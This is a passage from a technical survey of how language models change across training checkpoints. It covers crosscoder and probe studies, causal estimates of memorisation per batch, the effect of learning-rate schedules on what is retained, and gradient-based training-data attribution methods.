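He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Learning to Read Out* by training crosscoders directly on the rows of the output layer at 32 checkpoints, which requires no text. In three sizes of Pythia, the layer reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. OLMo 2 7B also seemed to reorganise early in training, but the team could not rule out chance.

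They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the subject's grammatical number from the hidden state. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The model's answers would therefore give too late a date for when the information was present. A probe can also learn a distinction that the model never uses, so its date is better treated as the earliest point at which the model could have used the information.

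To test whether it matters how fast the output layer learns, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in that layer's learning rate. The typical feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, at step 64 with the usual rate, and at step 32 with four times the usual rate. Higher rates also closed the gap between the probe and the model's answers sooner, but the final losses were within 0.06 of each other. Each setting had only one run. The output layer also makes up a much larger share of these models than of Pythia 1B, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models.

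### A comparison within each checkpoint

Researchers sometimes don't need to match features. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how models find facts stated in the prompt, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou measured how the hidden state changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob, first with the facts in this order and then with them reversed. The two changes should point the same way if the model looks up facts by name, and in opposite directions if it looks them up by order of mention.

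At the earliest of ten OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, after 5 billion tokens, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the model was distinguishing the questions by name. By 42 billion tokens the similarity had fallen to −0.61 and the model was distinguishing them by order of mention instead, although it still answered only half of them correctly. Zhou compares the directions of the two changes within each checkpoint and follows only their similarity over time, so rotation of the directions between checkpoints doesn't affect the comparison.

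Zhou also tried to make the model answer about the other fact by adding the average change to the hidden state at one layer. This worked best at 210 billion tokens, in 50% of cases, and less well later, as the representation became usable at different layers. A researcher who watched only that layer might wrongly conclude that the model was losing the ability.

### How the choice of checkpoints changes the result

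The feature for "woman" in the table shows that a feature's apparent history can depend on which checkpoints a study includes. When Bayazit and colleagues compared only the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, a similar feature belonged mainly to the earlier one, as if the model had dropped it. With the final checkpoint included, the feature was important at the beginning and again at the end. Their three-checkpoint comparison also has no checkpoint between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so a feature that seems to belong to the end of training could have formed at any point in between.

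He and colleagues found an even larger effect. In their main analysis of Pythia 1B, 24% of the output layer's features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. A claim such as "a quarter of features are temporary" therefore depends on the choice of checkpoints as much as on the model. Repeating the analysis with some checkpoints left out is an easy way to check which conclusions still hold.

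### Whether a tracked feature matters

A feature can be easy to trace across checkpoints and still have no effect on the model's answers. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) rebuilt activations from selected parts of a dictionary at successive checkpoints and put them back into the model. Across seven models, they needed much less of the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions than to preserve its activations, so much of what the dictionary captures has little effect on predictions.

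Ablation tests the gradient estimates directly by removing a feature and measuring the damage. Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time. The relative indirect effect predicted which checkpoint the removal would damage more, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the lengths of the directions. This supports the gradient estimates, but only for features already selected using them.

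Removing features one at a time can miss effects that several features share, just as removing one of forty documents about a fact can. Stecher and colleagues found no difference between broadly and narrowly active features when they removed them singly. They then removed whole groups of about 50 features across all four layers. The table gives the rise in loss, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
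|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow, equally active | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Persistent features mattered most in both models, but in the smaller model the intervals for the first two groups overlap. The paper reports that persistent features mattered 91 times as much as narrow ones in the smaller model, but that ratio comes from dividing by a number indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, the ratio is about two.

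Most of the effect came from the persistent features that are harder to interpret. Removing only the 32 with reasonably clear meanings, such as discourse markers and word endings, raised the loss by 0.001. Removing the other 19, mostly fragments of characters and encoding errors, raised it by 0.91. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55, but the result doesn't support the idea that the model depends mainly on the interpretable features.

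He and colleagues ran a more specific test with better controls. Using hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia 1B, they chose eight output-layer features on half of their agreement questions and tested them on the other half. Removing the eight features lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, while removing eight comparable random features gave 93%. Keeping only the eight gave 94%. The test combined these early hidden states with a reconstruction of the output layer from the end of training, and the two never existed together during training. The results therefore show that the eight features can carry the distinction, but the model at step 1,000 may have produced its own answers differently.

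## Measuring how much the model remembers of each batch

With checkpoints and the batch order, a researcher can also measure how much better a model predicts a piece of text because it trained on that text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call this gain memorisation. If the model trained on a batch at step *g*, its memorisation of the batch at checkpoint *c* is

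$$\tau_{g,c}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_c(g)-Y_c(\infty)\,\big]$$

Here *Y*(*g*) is the log-likelihood that the checkpoint gives a sequence from the batch. *Y*(∞) is the log-likelihood it would have given the same sequence if the model had never trained on it, and 𝔼 is the average over the batch. The subtraction matters because some text is easy to predict. Late in training, a model can continue a list of the numbers from one to a hundred almost perfectly, whether or not that list was in its data.

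Running the checkpoint on the batch gives the first quantity. Nobody can observe the second, because the model did train on the batch. Retraining without the batch would approximate it, but a Pythia run has 143,000 batches, and each would need its own retraining run. Earlier researchers trained many models on different subsets of the data and compared those trained on an example with those that were not. Lesci and colleagues point out that this method averages over seeds and batch orders, so it measures what a type of model tends to memorise rather than what a particular model has memorised.

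### Estimating the missing score

The simplest substitute is text that the model never trained on. If the developers shuffled their data well and the unseen text comes from the same source, a batch and a set of unseen sequences are two random samples of the same material. The score on the unseen text then estimates what the batch would have scored without training. With a bar for the average over sequences, this gives the difference estimator:

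$$\hat\tau^{\,\text{diff}}_{g,c}=\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_c(\infty)$$

Suppose that a model has these (invented) log-likelihoods per token at the checkpoints before and after it trains on a batch:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −2.50 | −2.30 | 0.20 |
| Unseen text | −2.52 | −2.45 | 0.07 |

The difference estimator gives −2.30 − (−2.45) = 0.15. But 0.02 of that can't be memorisation, because the batch was slightly easier and was already ahead by that much before the model had read it.

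The difference-in-differences estimator, which Lesci and colleagues take from econometrics, removes this head start. It assumes that without training on the batch, the model's score on it would have risen by the same 0.07 as its score on unseen text. The missing score is then −2.50 + 0.07 = −2.43, and the real score is 0.13 higher. In general,

$$\hat\tau^{\,\text{did}}_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

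where *g* − 1 stands for the last checkpoint before the model read the batch. In the example this is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13, which means that training on the batch made a typical token in it about 14% more probable.

One of the estimate's two assumptions is parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the batch, it would have improved on the batch as much as on the unseen text. This is easier to satisfy than the difference estimator's requirement that the two texts be samples of the same material, because the texts can differ in difficulty. The weaker assumption helps with the deduplicated Pythia models, whose developers removed near-copies from the training text but not from the validation text. But parallel trends would fail if someone compared a batch of code with unseen English at the point where CrystalCoder's developers added code to the data, because the model would start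 improving at all code, including code it had not trained on.

The other assumption, no anticipation, is that a batch has no effect on the model before the model trains on it. This is necessarily true if the batch order is right. But if the rebuilt order is off by one interval, the model may already have trained on the batch by the "before" checkpoint. The starting score then includes the gain, and the estimate comes out near zero or negative.

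Comparing each text with itself also reduces noise. If a sequence's scores before and after have a correlation of ρ, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau^{\,\text{did}})=2(1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(\hat\tau^{\,\text{diff}})$$

so difference-in-differences is more precise whenever ρ is above 0.5. For example, suppose that scores differ between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, and a researcher tests 100 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones. The difference estimator has a standard error of about 0.05, which would hide a gain of 0.02. If ρ is 0.99, the standard error of the other estimator is only 0.007.

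### Pythia's memorisation profiles

Lesci and colleagues applied this method to the deduplicated Pythia models. They left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the recorded data order. This fits the other evidence that its training data is mislabelled.

The team treated all the batches in each 1,000-step interval between checkpoints as one group. They drew ten batches at random from each group and ten sequences from each batch, which gave 14,300 training sequences across the 143 groups in the run. They also took 2,000 sequences from the Pile's validation set. They scored all the sequences at 96 checkpoints, stopping at step 95,000, just before the models began their second pass through the data. This work needed only a server with a single graphics processor.

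Grouping the batches makes the result slightly less precise. At the checkpoint that ends an interval, the model has just been trained on the group's last batch, but it was trained on the first batch 1,000 steps earlier. The gain "right after training" is therefore an average that already includes some forgetting.

The estimates form a grid called a memorisation profile, with a row for each group and a column for each checkpoint. Here is a small invented one:

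| Group ending at step | Checkpoint 10,000 | Checkpoint 20,000 | Checkpoint 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | – | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 30,000 | – | – | 0.13 |

Each row shows how the model's memory of one group fades. The diagonal shows the gain right after training on that group, and the last column shows how much of the gain is left at the end. In this example, the model gains most from the earliest group but remembers the latest one best at the end.

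The real profiles have the same pattern. The immediate gain was larger early in training and shrank as the learning rate fell. Memory of each group then faded for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. By step 95,000, memorisation was undetectable for many groups and strongest for the most recent ones. Researchers also use this recency effect to test whether one model descends from another. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model had no detectable memory of a group beyond the first checkpoint after it.

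The model may still remember a little of a batch that shows no detectable memorisation. The grid for the first pass has 4,560 entries, so testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would give about 228 false positives even if the model remembered nothing. Lesci and colleagues used wider confidence intervals to allow for this, which also makes small effects easier to miss.

They suggest that the learning rate explains both the fading and the recency effect. At a high rate, each batch changes the weights a lot, but the batches that follow do too, and they overwrite what the model has just learned. At a low rate, the model learns less from each batch but also forgets less. This is plausible but hard to test with Pythia, because the learning rate falls steadily for nearly the whole run, so late batches always have a low rate.

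Profiles were similar across models, and the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. The two smallest models' profiles predicted it less well, possibly because their training was unstable. A developer could use a small model's profile to estimate what a large model will remember before training it. However, all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order with similar schedules, so the estimate is reliable only if the small model is trained the same way as the large one.

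### Why Pythia's developers found no effect of position

A year earlier, Biderman and colleagues, who developed Pythia, had looked for a similar effect and found none. They expected the model to memorise more of the text seen later in training, because it would have had less time to absorb it into its general knowledge. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced exactly the next 32. They then counted the memorised sequences in each successive set of 512.

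If memorised sequences turn up independently and at a constant average rate of λ per set, the chance that a set contains *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The counts fitted this distribution very well, both with and without deduplication. The team concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

Their test could easily miss a moderate effect. They judged the fit from a plot that compares the observed counts, sorted by size, with the predicted ones. Sorting loses the order in which the counts occurred. Suppose the average rose steadily from 4.5 memorised sequences per set at the start of training to 5.5 at the end, an increase of 22%. The variance of the counts would be only 1.7% higher than under a Poisson distribution, which would be almost invisible on such a plot. Comparing the average count in the first and last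 tenths of training would be a more direct test.

Repeated text could also hide the effect. Most of the text that Pythia can reproduce word for word occurs many times in its training data. If a software licence appears 500 times throughout the run, the model can reproduce it at the end, and the test counts all 500 copies as memorised, including the first. A copy's position is then weak evidence of when the model memorised the text.

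Eichin and colleagues found a possible reason why repetition matters so much. In Pythia 1B, they compared memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur five times or fewer. Updates from other text tended to weaken the model's memory of the often-repeated sequences, so it had to keep seeing them to retain them, but those updates had almost no effect on average on its memory of the rare ones. If this is right, memory of either kind should depend little on a sequence's position in the training order. But the team selected sequences that the finished model could reproduce, which excludes every rare sequence that the model memorised and later forgot, and position would matter most for those.

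### What Amber's developers measured

Amber's developers, Liu and colleagues, used the same 32-token prompts but gave partial credit, scoring the share of the next 32 tokens that the model got right. They sampled 1,000 sequences from each of the 360 data chunks and tested ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint scored much higher on the chunks it had been trained on most recently than on earlier ones. Amber reproduced more than 1% of the sampled sequences perfectly.

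A chunk's score dropped a little once the model moved on, but then rose again as training continued. The rise might look like a returning memory, but it could simply mean that the model was getting better at predicting text in general. Amber offers an easy way to check. Its chunks all have the same mixture of text, so those that a checkpoint has not yet reached are a fair sample of unseen text. Subtracting their average score gives the difference estimator. (The first four chunks should be left out, since the model read them again at the very end.)

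The three studies measured different things:

| | Biderman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Lesci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia 12B | Amber | Pythia, several sizes |
| Score | All 32 tokens correct | Share of 32 tokens correct | Log-likelihood |
| Subtracts a score for unseen text | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoints | Finished model | Ten | 96 |
| Best-remembered text | Evenly spread | Latest chunks | Latest groups |

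Lesci and colleagues suspect that the choice of score and statistics explains why they disagree with Pythia's developers. A verbatim test can miss most of what the log-likelihood detects, because the right token can become more probable without becoming the model's top choice. When they repeated their analysis using the share of tokens predicted correctly, they no longer detected most of the immediate memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model.

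The results are therefore compatible. Pythia's developers showed that text the finished model can recite is spread fairly evenly over its training data. This is useful to people worried that a model will reproduce a copyrighted page, but it does not show that the model remembers all its batches equally well, which is the question the other two studies address.

### Problems with verbatim tests

Another weakness of tests that require an exact match is that one different token is enough to fail them. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised by Pythia models, probably because of small numerical differences between computers and software. Most of the tokens in these sequences still matched.

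A verbatim test also assumes that the model could not have produced the text without training on it, which is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but wrong for a predictable one. The same problem affects the claim by Eichin and colleagues that much memorisation happens very early. They compared 64 memorised sequences with 64 controls and found that the model predicted the memorised sequences better than their controls from about step 256 if they were often repeated, and from about step 1,000 if they were rare.

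Memorisation can't be the main explanation for the rare sequences. By step 1,000 the model has trained on only 0.7% of its text, so a sequence that occurs five times at random points in the run has about a 3% chance of appearing by then. Most of the early gap must come from text that was easier to begin with, or that resembled something the model had already trained on. A difference-in-differences estimate would have removed any advantage a sequence had before the model first trained on it.

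### Moving the same text to a different position

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to put the same text at different points in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data for a new family of models. They randomly chose how many times each text would appear, from zero to 256. The texts with zero copies can be used to estimate the missing score, because they differ only by chance from the texts the model read.

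Six of the models, each with a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, had the texts inserted during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the insertions were all in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised the texts. Intermediate checkpoints showed that it forgot them once the insertions stopped. When the insertions were all in the last quarter, the finished model memorised more than a model trained with the same texts inserted throughout the run.

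This is strong evidence that position matters when text appears in only one part of a run. The first-quarter result is especially convincing because the model forgot the copies even though the team packed them into a quarter of the usual space. The last-quarter result is harder to interpret because the dense repetition may have helped as well as the late position. The team also ran each timing only once. The family's 8-billion-parameter models memorised text from fewer copies than the smaller ones did, so a larger model might retain some of the text from the first quarter.

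The choice of score also mattered for the Hubble models. An 8-billion-parameter model's loss on Wikipedia passages showed clear memorisation after training on four copies, but a verbatim test detected none until there were 16.

*Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to isolate the effect of a single batch's position in training. The researcher fixes the batch at one position, shuffles all the others several times, averages the finished models' scores on the fixed batch, and repeats this at other positions. To avoid retraining for every order, the method estimates the final weights from gradients collected along one reference run. The number of gradient calculations grows with the square of the number of batches. For a full Pythia run this would be about 20 billion, so the method is practical only for short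 runs or for large groups of batches.

### The learning rate decides which batches last

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) found that a model often doesn't remember its last batch best, so recency can't be the whole explanation. They trained models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters under different learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. They used each finished model to score its training batches in the order it had trained on them. The batches were random samples of the same data, so the curve of these scores has the same shape as the last column of a memorisation profile.

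In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model best remembered text it had seen before the drop. It had less time to forget text it saw after the drop, but the learning rate was then so low that those batches hardly changed its weights.

Bergsma and colleagues explain this by treating the final weights as a weighted average of all the updates in the run. In the notation used earlier for AdamW, where α is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, the contribution of update *i* in a run of *T* steps is

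$$c_i=\alpha_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\alpha_j\lambda)$$

The factor αᵢλ reflects how much the update changed the weights when it happened. The product is the share of that change left after the decay in all later steps. If αλ stays at 0.0001, for example, an update made 10,000 steps before the end keeps about 37% of its original size.

This formula alone predicts too much memory of early text, because an old update also becomes less useful as the rest of the network changes around it. The team therefore added a correction for how far training had progressed:

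$$\hat L(t)=1-c(t)^{0.5}\,t^{\,m}$$

Here *t* is the fraction of training completed and *L* is the predicted loss on a batch from that point, on a relative scale. A rule for choosing *m*, fitted on the smallest models, predicted the shape of the curves for models up to 3.3 billion parameters with a correlation of about 0.98.

These experiments support but also limit the explanation that Lesci and colleagues could only suggest. Pythia and Amber both ended training at a tenth of their peak learning rates, so even their last batches changed the weights noticeably. The Pythia analysis stopped at step 95,000, when the rate was still about a third of its peak. Under those conditions, the model would naturally remember the latest text best. When the learning rate falls to zero, the model best remembers text from slightly before the end of the run.

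The curves also predicted where in training useful text helps most. In one set of experiments, the team trained ten models for each schedule, placing the same code in a different tenth of training for each model. The models performed best on new code when the training code was at the low point of the curve. The same reasoning may explain why Meta saw no improvement on school maths problems after training its largest Llama 3 model on such problems at the very end. That final phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero.

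A formula based on the optimizer can't predict which individual sequences a model will memorise, and it leaves out how readily the model absorbs text at each stage. Duan and colleagues (2024), cited in a position paper on training dynamics by Biderman and colleagues, found that models absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. This is surprising because a model has more unused capacity before that. Very early models may not know enough about language to store a passage word for word. Biderman and colleagues treat the combined effect of capacity, linguistic knowledge and competing text as an open problem.

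### Where to put sensitive text

These findings matter to a developer who must include text such as personal records but doesn't want the model to repeat it. Pythia's developers warn that placing such text at the beginning or end of training will not make memorisation less likely. They still recommend the beginning, but only so that the developer can notice and act on a problem in a partly trained model. Lesci and colleagues and Wei and colleagues also recommend placing it early, but they do so because they expect the model to forget it.

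The Hubble experiments support the second view, provided that the text appears only early in training. A second pass through the data, as in the deduplicated Pythia models, would undo the benefit by repeating the early text late in the run. Copies the developer missed would have the same effect.

A model can also regain the ability to reproduce forgotten text without seeing an exact copy of it again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses models could reproduce during fine-tuning. The models forgot some addresses as they memorised others, and they could reproduce some forgotten addresses again when later text shared fragments with them. A developer who tests only the final checkpoint could therefore miss an address that the model would have reproduced slightly earlier or after a little more training. Pretraining may behave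 differently, but the result is a reason to test several checkpoints.

Placing private records early in training has a drawback for projects that publish intermediate checkpoints, because a public checkpoint from the first quarter of training may still reproduce a record that the finished model no longer can. Adding more ordinary text also reduces the risk. Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized a text less strongly than those trained on 100 billion, given the same number of copies.

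## Tracing a behaviour to training examples with gradients

Measures of memorisation show how training on a text changes a model's predictions of that same text, but not which text made the model better at something else, such as answering a question about the invented Orrendal Bridge. Researchers could find out by retraining the model without each example in turn, but this would take too long because a single Pythia interval contains about a million sequences. They instead use gradients to estimate the results of retraining.

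### From a gradient to an influence score

The gradient of the loss on a training example measures how fast that loss would rise as each weight increases. Training on the example moves the weights against this gradient. If the gradient of the loss on a test question points in a similar direction, training on the example also lowers the loss on that question.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The training example's gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the question's is (0.3, 0.1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the example lowers the loss on the question by about 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the total were negative, the step would raise the loss on the question.

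TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) adds up products like this over several checkpoints. It is easy to use, but it ignores how later training affects each change. Bae, Lin and colleagues consider it unclear how TracIn's scores relate to the effect of removing an example (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024).

The classical influence function, which comes from statistics, estimates the effect of removing a training example. It assumes that training has found the weights θ* with the lowest average loss over all *N* examples, where the examples' gradients cancel out. Without one of the examples, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so the lowest point moves to where they do. The move is smaller when the curvature is higher, because curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with a single weight, the estimated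 move is *g*/(*Nh*), where *g* is the removed example's gradient and *h* is the curvature.

With many weights the curvature is a matrix *H*, called the Hessian, and dividing by *h* becomes multiplying by the inverse of *H*. Removing example *z* then changes the loss on the test question by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

A positive result means the example was helping. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 200 trillion for a model with 14 million parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

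The formula uses only the final weights. Two identical examples have identical gradients at those weights, so they get the same score even if the model trained on one at step 1,000 and the other at step 142,000. The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, but developers usually stop training a language model well before that, often after about one pass through the data.

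### Dropping an example from one step

A researcher who knows the batch order can ask a more precise question: how would the final loss change if one example had been missing from the step that used it, and every other batch had stayed the same? Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call this change the trajectory-specific leave-one-out score. They take the definition from work that Hara and colleagues published in 2019. If θ with subscript *T* stands for the final weights, and the prime marks the run without example *z* at step *s*, the score is

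$$\text{TSLOO}_s(z)=L_{\text{test}}(\theta'_T)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta_T)$$

Identical copies can now have different scores. An exact calculation would need a new training run for each example, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation. They give the example a weight of 1 − ε in its batch, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = 1 removes the example. Just after step *s*, the weights change with ε at the rate

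$$\frac{d\theta_{s+1}}{d\varepsilon}=\alpha_s\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

This is the update that the example would have contributed, with its sign reversed. Every later step *k* starts from slightly displaced weights. Under plain gradient descent, where *L* with subscript *k* is the total loss on batch *k*, that step is

$$\theta_{k+1}(\varepsilon)=\theta_k(\varepsilon)-\alpha_k\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k(\varepsilon))$$

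Differentiating both sides shows what the step does to the displacement:

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\varepsilon}=(I-\alpha_k H_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\varepsilon}$$

Here *H* with subscript *k* is the curvature of the loss on batch *k*, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Applying this to every step up to the end of training, and multiplying by the gradient of the test question, gives

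$$\text{TSLOO}_s(z)\approx\alpha_s\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\alpha_k H_k)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

Each later training step multiplies the example's remaining effect by 1 − (learning rate × curvature). If leaving out the example shifts the weights in a direction where the loss curves upwards, later batches push them back towards where they would have been with it.

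For a single weight, if the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01, each later step leaves 99% of an earlier update's effect. About 37% is left after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. If the product is only 0.0001, 95% is left after 500 steps. A real model has directions of both high and low curvature, so one document can leave a lasting change in some directions and almost none in others. In the formula by Bergsma and colleagues, weight decay shrinks old updates in the same way.

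The single weight also shows how the classical score relates to this one. Suppose that the learning rate and curvature never change, and that the example is equally likely to appear at any step of a long run. Adding up its effect over all the possible positions gives

$$\alpha+\alpha(1-\alpha h)+\alpha(1-\alpha h)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{h}$$

which is the division by *h* in the classical formula. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for many weights. The classical influence function is therefore roughly an average over positions. It gives the same score to a copy from the last step, whose effect is intact, and to a copy from 500 steps earlier, whose effect has nearly gone.

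The approximation treats removing an example as a small change, and it describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW or a similar optimizer. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error stays below a bound that does not grow with the length of the run. One condition is a particular learning-rate schedule, but their language-model experiments used a different one.

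### Working backwards through the run

Multiplying out the formula directly would require the curvature of every batch. Data value embedding, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, builds an approximate curvature from the gradients of the examples in the batch. The training program saves a compressed gradient for every example at the step that uses it. After training, the researcher works backwards:

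1. At the last step, multiply each example's gradient by the learning rate. The result is the example's embedding, a list of numbers that describes its effect on the final weights.
2. Combine these embeddings and gradients into a matrix *M*, which summarises the later training.
3. At the step before, calculate each example's embedding *e* from its gradient *g* as *e* = α(*g* − *Mg*).
4. Add the products of the new embeddings and gradients to *M*, and repeat until step 0.

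The researcher scores an example against a question by multiplying the example's embedding by the question's gradient at the final weights. The researcher can come up with the question after training.

Suppose a model with one weight trains on the same example three times in a row, with a gradient of 1 each time and a learning rate of 0.1. The last copy's embedding is 0.1. *M* is then 0.1, so the middle copy's embedding is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. *M* rises to 0.19, so the first copy's embedding is 0.1 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.081. The classical influence function would give all three copies the same score.

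An example loses the most influence when later examples have similar gradients. Wang and colleagues point out that this loss of influence differs from forgetting. If a model trains on one text about quantum computing and later on many others on the same subject, removing the first makes little difference, although the model has not forgotten the subject. In the bridge example, the sixty sequences after step 42,000 could reduce the scores of the earlier twenty-three to almost zero, even if the model first learned the fact from those twenty-three.

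A low score for the final model therefore doesn't rule out an early document as the cause of an early change. The researcher should estimate the document's influence on the checkpoint where the behaviour appeared, in this case step 42,000. A variant of data value embedding can do this by starting the backward calculation from several checkpoints in parallel, then combining the results to give an example's influence on any of those checkpoints that came after it in training.

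The drawback is that the embeddings need a lot of storage. They took up 171 gigabytes for a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of the Pile, so the whole Pile would need about 17 terabytes with the same settings. Public releases such as Pythia's contain checkpoints but not the gradients of individual examples. Wang and colleagues suggest treating all the training between two checkpoints as a single update and calculating the gradients at the later checkpoint. With Pythia, this would merge 1,000 steps into one, and the calculation would ignore the order of the data within each interval.

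### Dividing the run into segments

SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the learning rate, the average gradient and the curvature as constant within each. For a segment of *K* steps and a single weight, the share of an earlier effect that survives is

$$S=e^{-\alpha K h}$$

With a learning rate times curvature of 0.01 and 500 steps, this gives 0.67%, almost the same as multiplying 0.99 by itself 500 times. If the segment contains *N* examples, one with average gradient *g* changes the weight by the end of the segment by about

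$$r=\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\alpha K h}}{h}\,g$$

The example's effect on the final weight is *r* multiplied by the *S* of every later segment. In a very long segment, the exponential approaches zero, so *r* approaches *g*/(*Nh*), the classical result.

SOURCE averages over the positions an example could have had within its segment, so it can't distinguish two copies in the same one. In return, the researcher needs to know only which segment the example was in. These are the requirements of the main methods, apart from the training text itself:

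| Method | What the researcher must store | How precisely it takes position into account |
|---|---|---|
| Classical influence function | Final weights | Not at all |
| Exact calculation through every step | Weights at every step | To the step |
| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient for every example at the step that used it | To the step |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints (six in most tests) | To the segment |

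SOURCE also has to estimate the curvature and the training gradients at each checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as the classical method. A version that needs less computation averages the weights within each segment first.

Bae and colleagues tested the methods by retraining models on random subsets of the data and checking how well each method predicted which models would do better on a given test item. SOURCE beat the other methods on nearly every task, including language modelling with a 120-million-parameter model. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or had used one dataset and then another, both of which are common in pretraining. But all the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

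The direct evidence for data value embedding comes from much smaller models. Wang and colleagues removed 100 examples, one at a time, from the training of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one type of network, the method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the real effects of removing an example from only the last of ten passes through the data, and 0.68 with the effects of removing it from all ten. The first test is easier because little training follows the removal. Neither test shows how well the method would estimate the effect of a document that a language model read 100,000 steps before the end of training.

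### Three periods of influence

Wang and colleagues used their method to follow influence through the pretraining of a new model with the same design as Pythia-410M. They trained it on 1% of the Pile in batches of 16 sequences. For each batch, they estimated the average influence of its examples on the final model's loss on the Pile's validation text, and divided the result by the learning rate at that step. The scores fell into three periods:

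- For about the first 2,000 steps, influence was very high.
- It then dropped and stayed low through the early and middle part of training.
- Later it rose gradually, so that the later a batch came, the more influence it had.

They explain this by the size of the gradients. The first gradients are large and shrink quickly, so later batches are too weak to undo much of the early changes. In the middle of training, gradients are about as large as those that follow, and many steps remain in which their effects can fade. The last batches have little training after them. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch went through the same three periods. When the team continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, the late rise did not appear.

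Dividing by the learning rate makes the beginning look more important than it was. During the warm-up, which lasted for the first 2,000 steps, the learning rate rose from near zero. If it rose in a straight line, the rate at step 20 was only 1% of its peak, and the division removes this difference. The curve therefore shows how sensitive the final model would be to an update at each step if every step used the same learning rate, not how much each batch contributed.

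The high early influence is compatible with the finding that models remember recent text best, because the two results come from different measurements. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a batch on text in general. Memorisation estimates compare the model's score on the batch with its score on unseen text, so any benefit the batch brings to both cancels out.

Suppose an early batch lowers the final model's loss by 0.010 both on itself and on unseen text. It has a clear influence on the general loss but shows no memorisation. If a late batch lowers the loss by 0.030 on itself and by 0.002 on unseen text, it has less general influence, but its memorisation is the difference, 0.028. A model can learn from early batches which words are common, for example, without memorising the particular sentences.

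One of the team's examples fits this account. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes and tested it on a passage from the training data about a military video game. After the second and third passes, the passage itself influenced the model's prediction most. After the first pass, a text about the history of war had more influence than the passage did. Wang and colleagues think this is because the passage had appeared during the period of low influence.

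### One run or many

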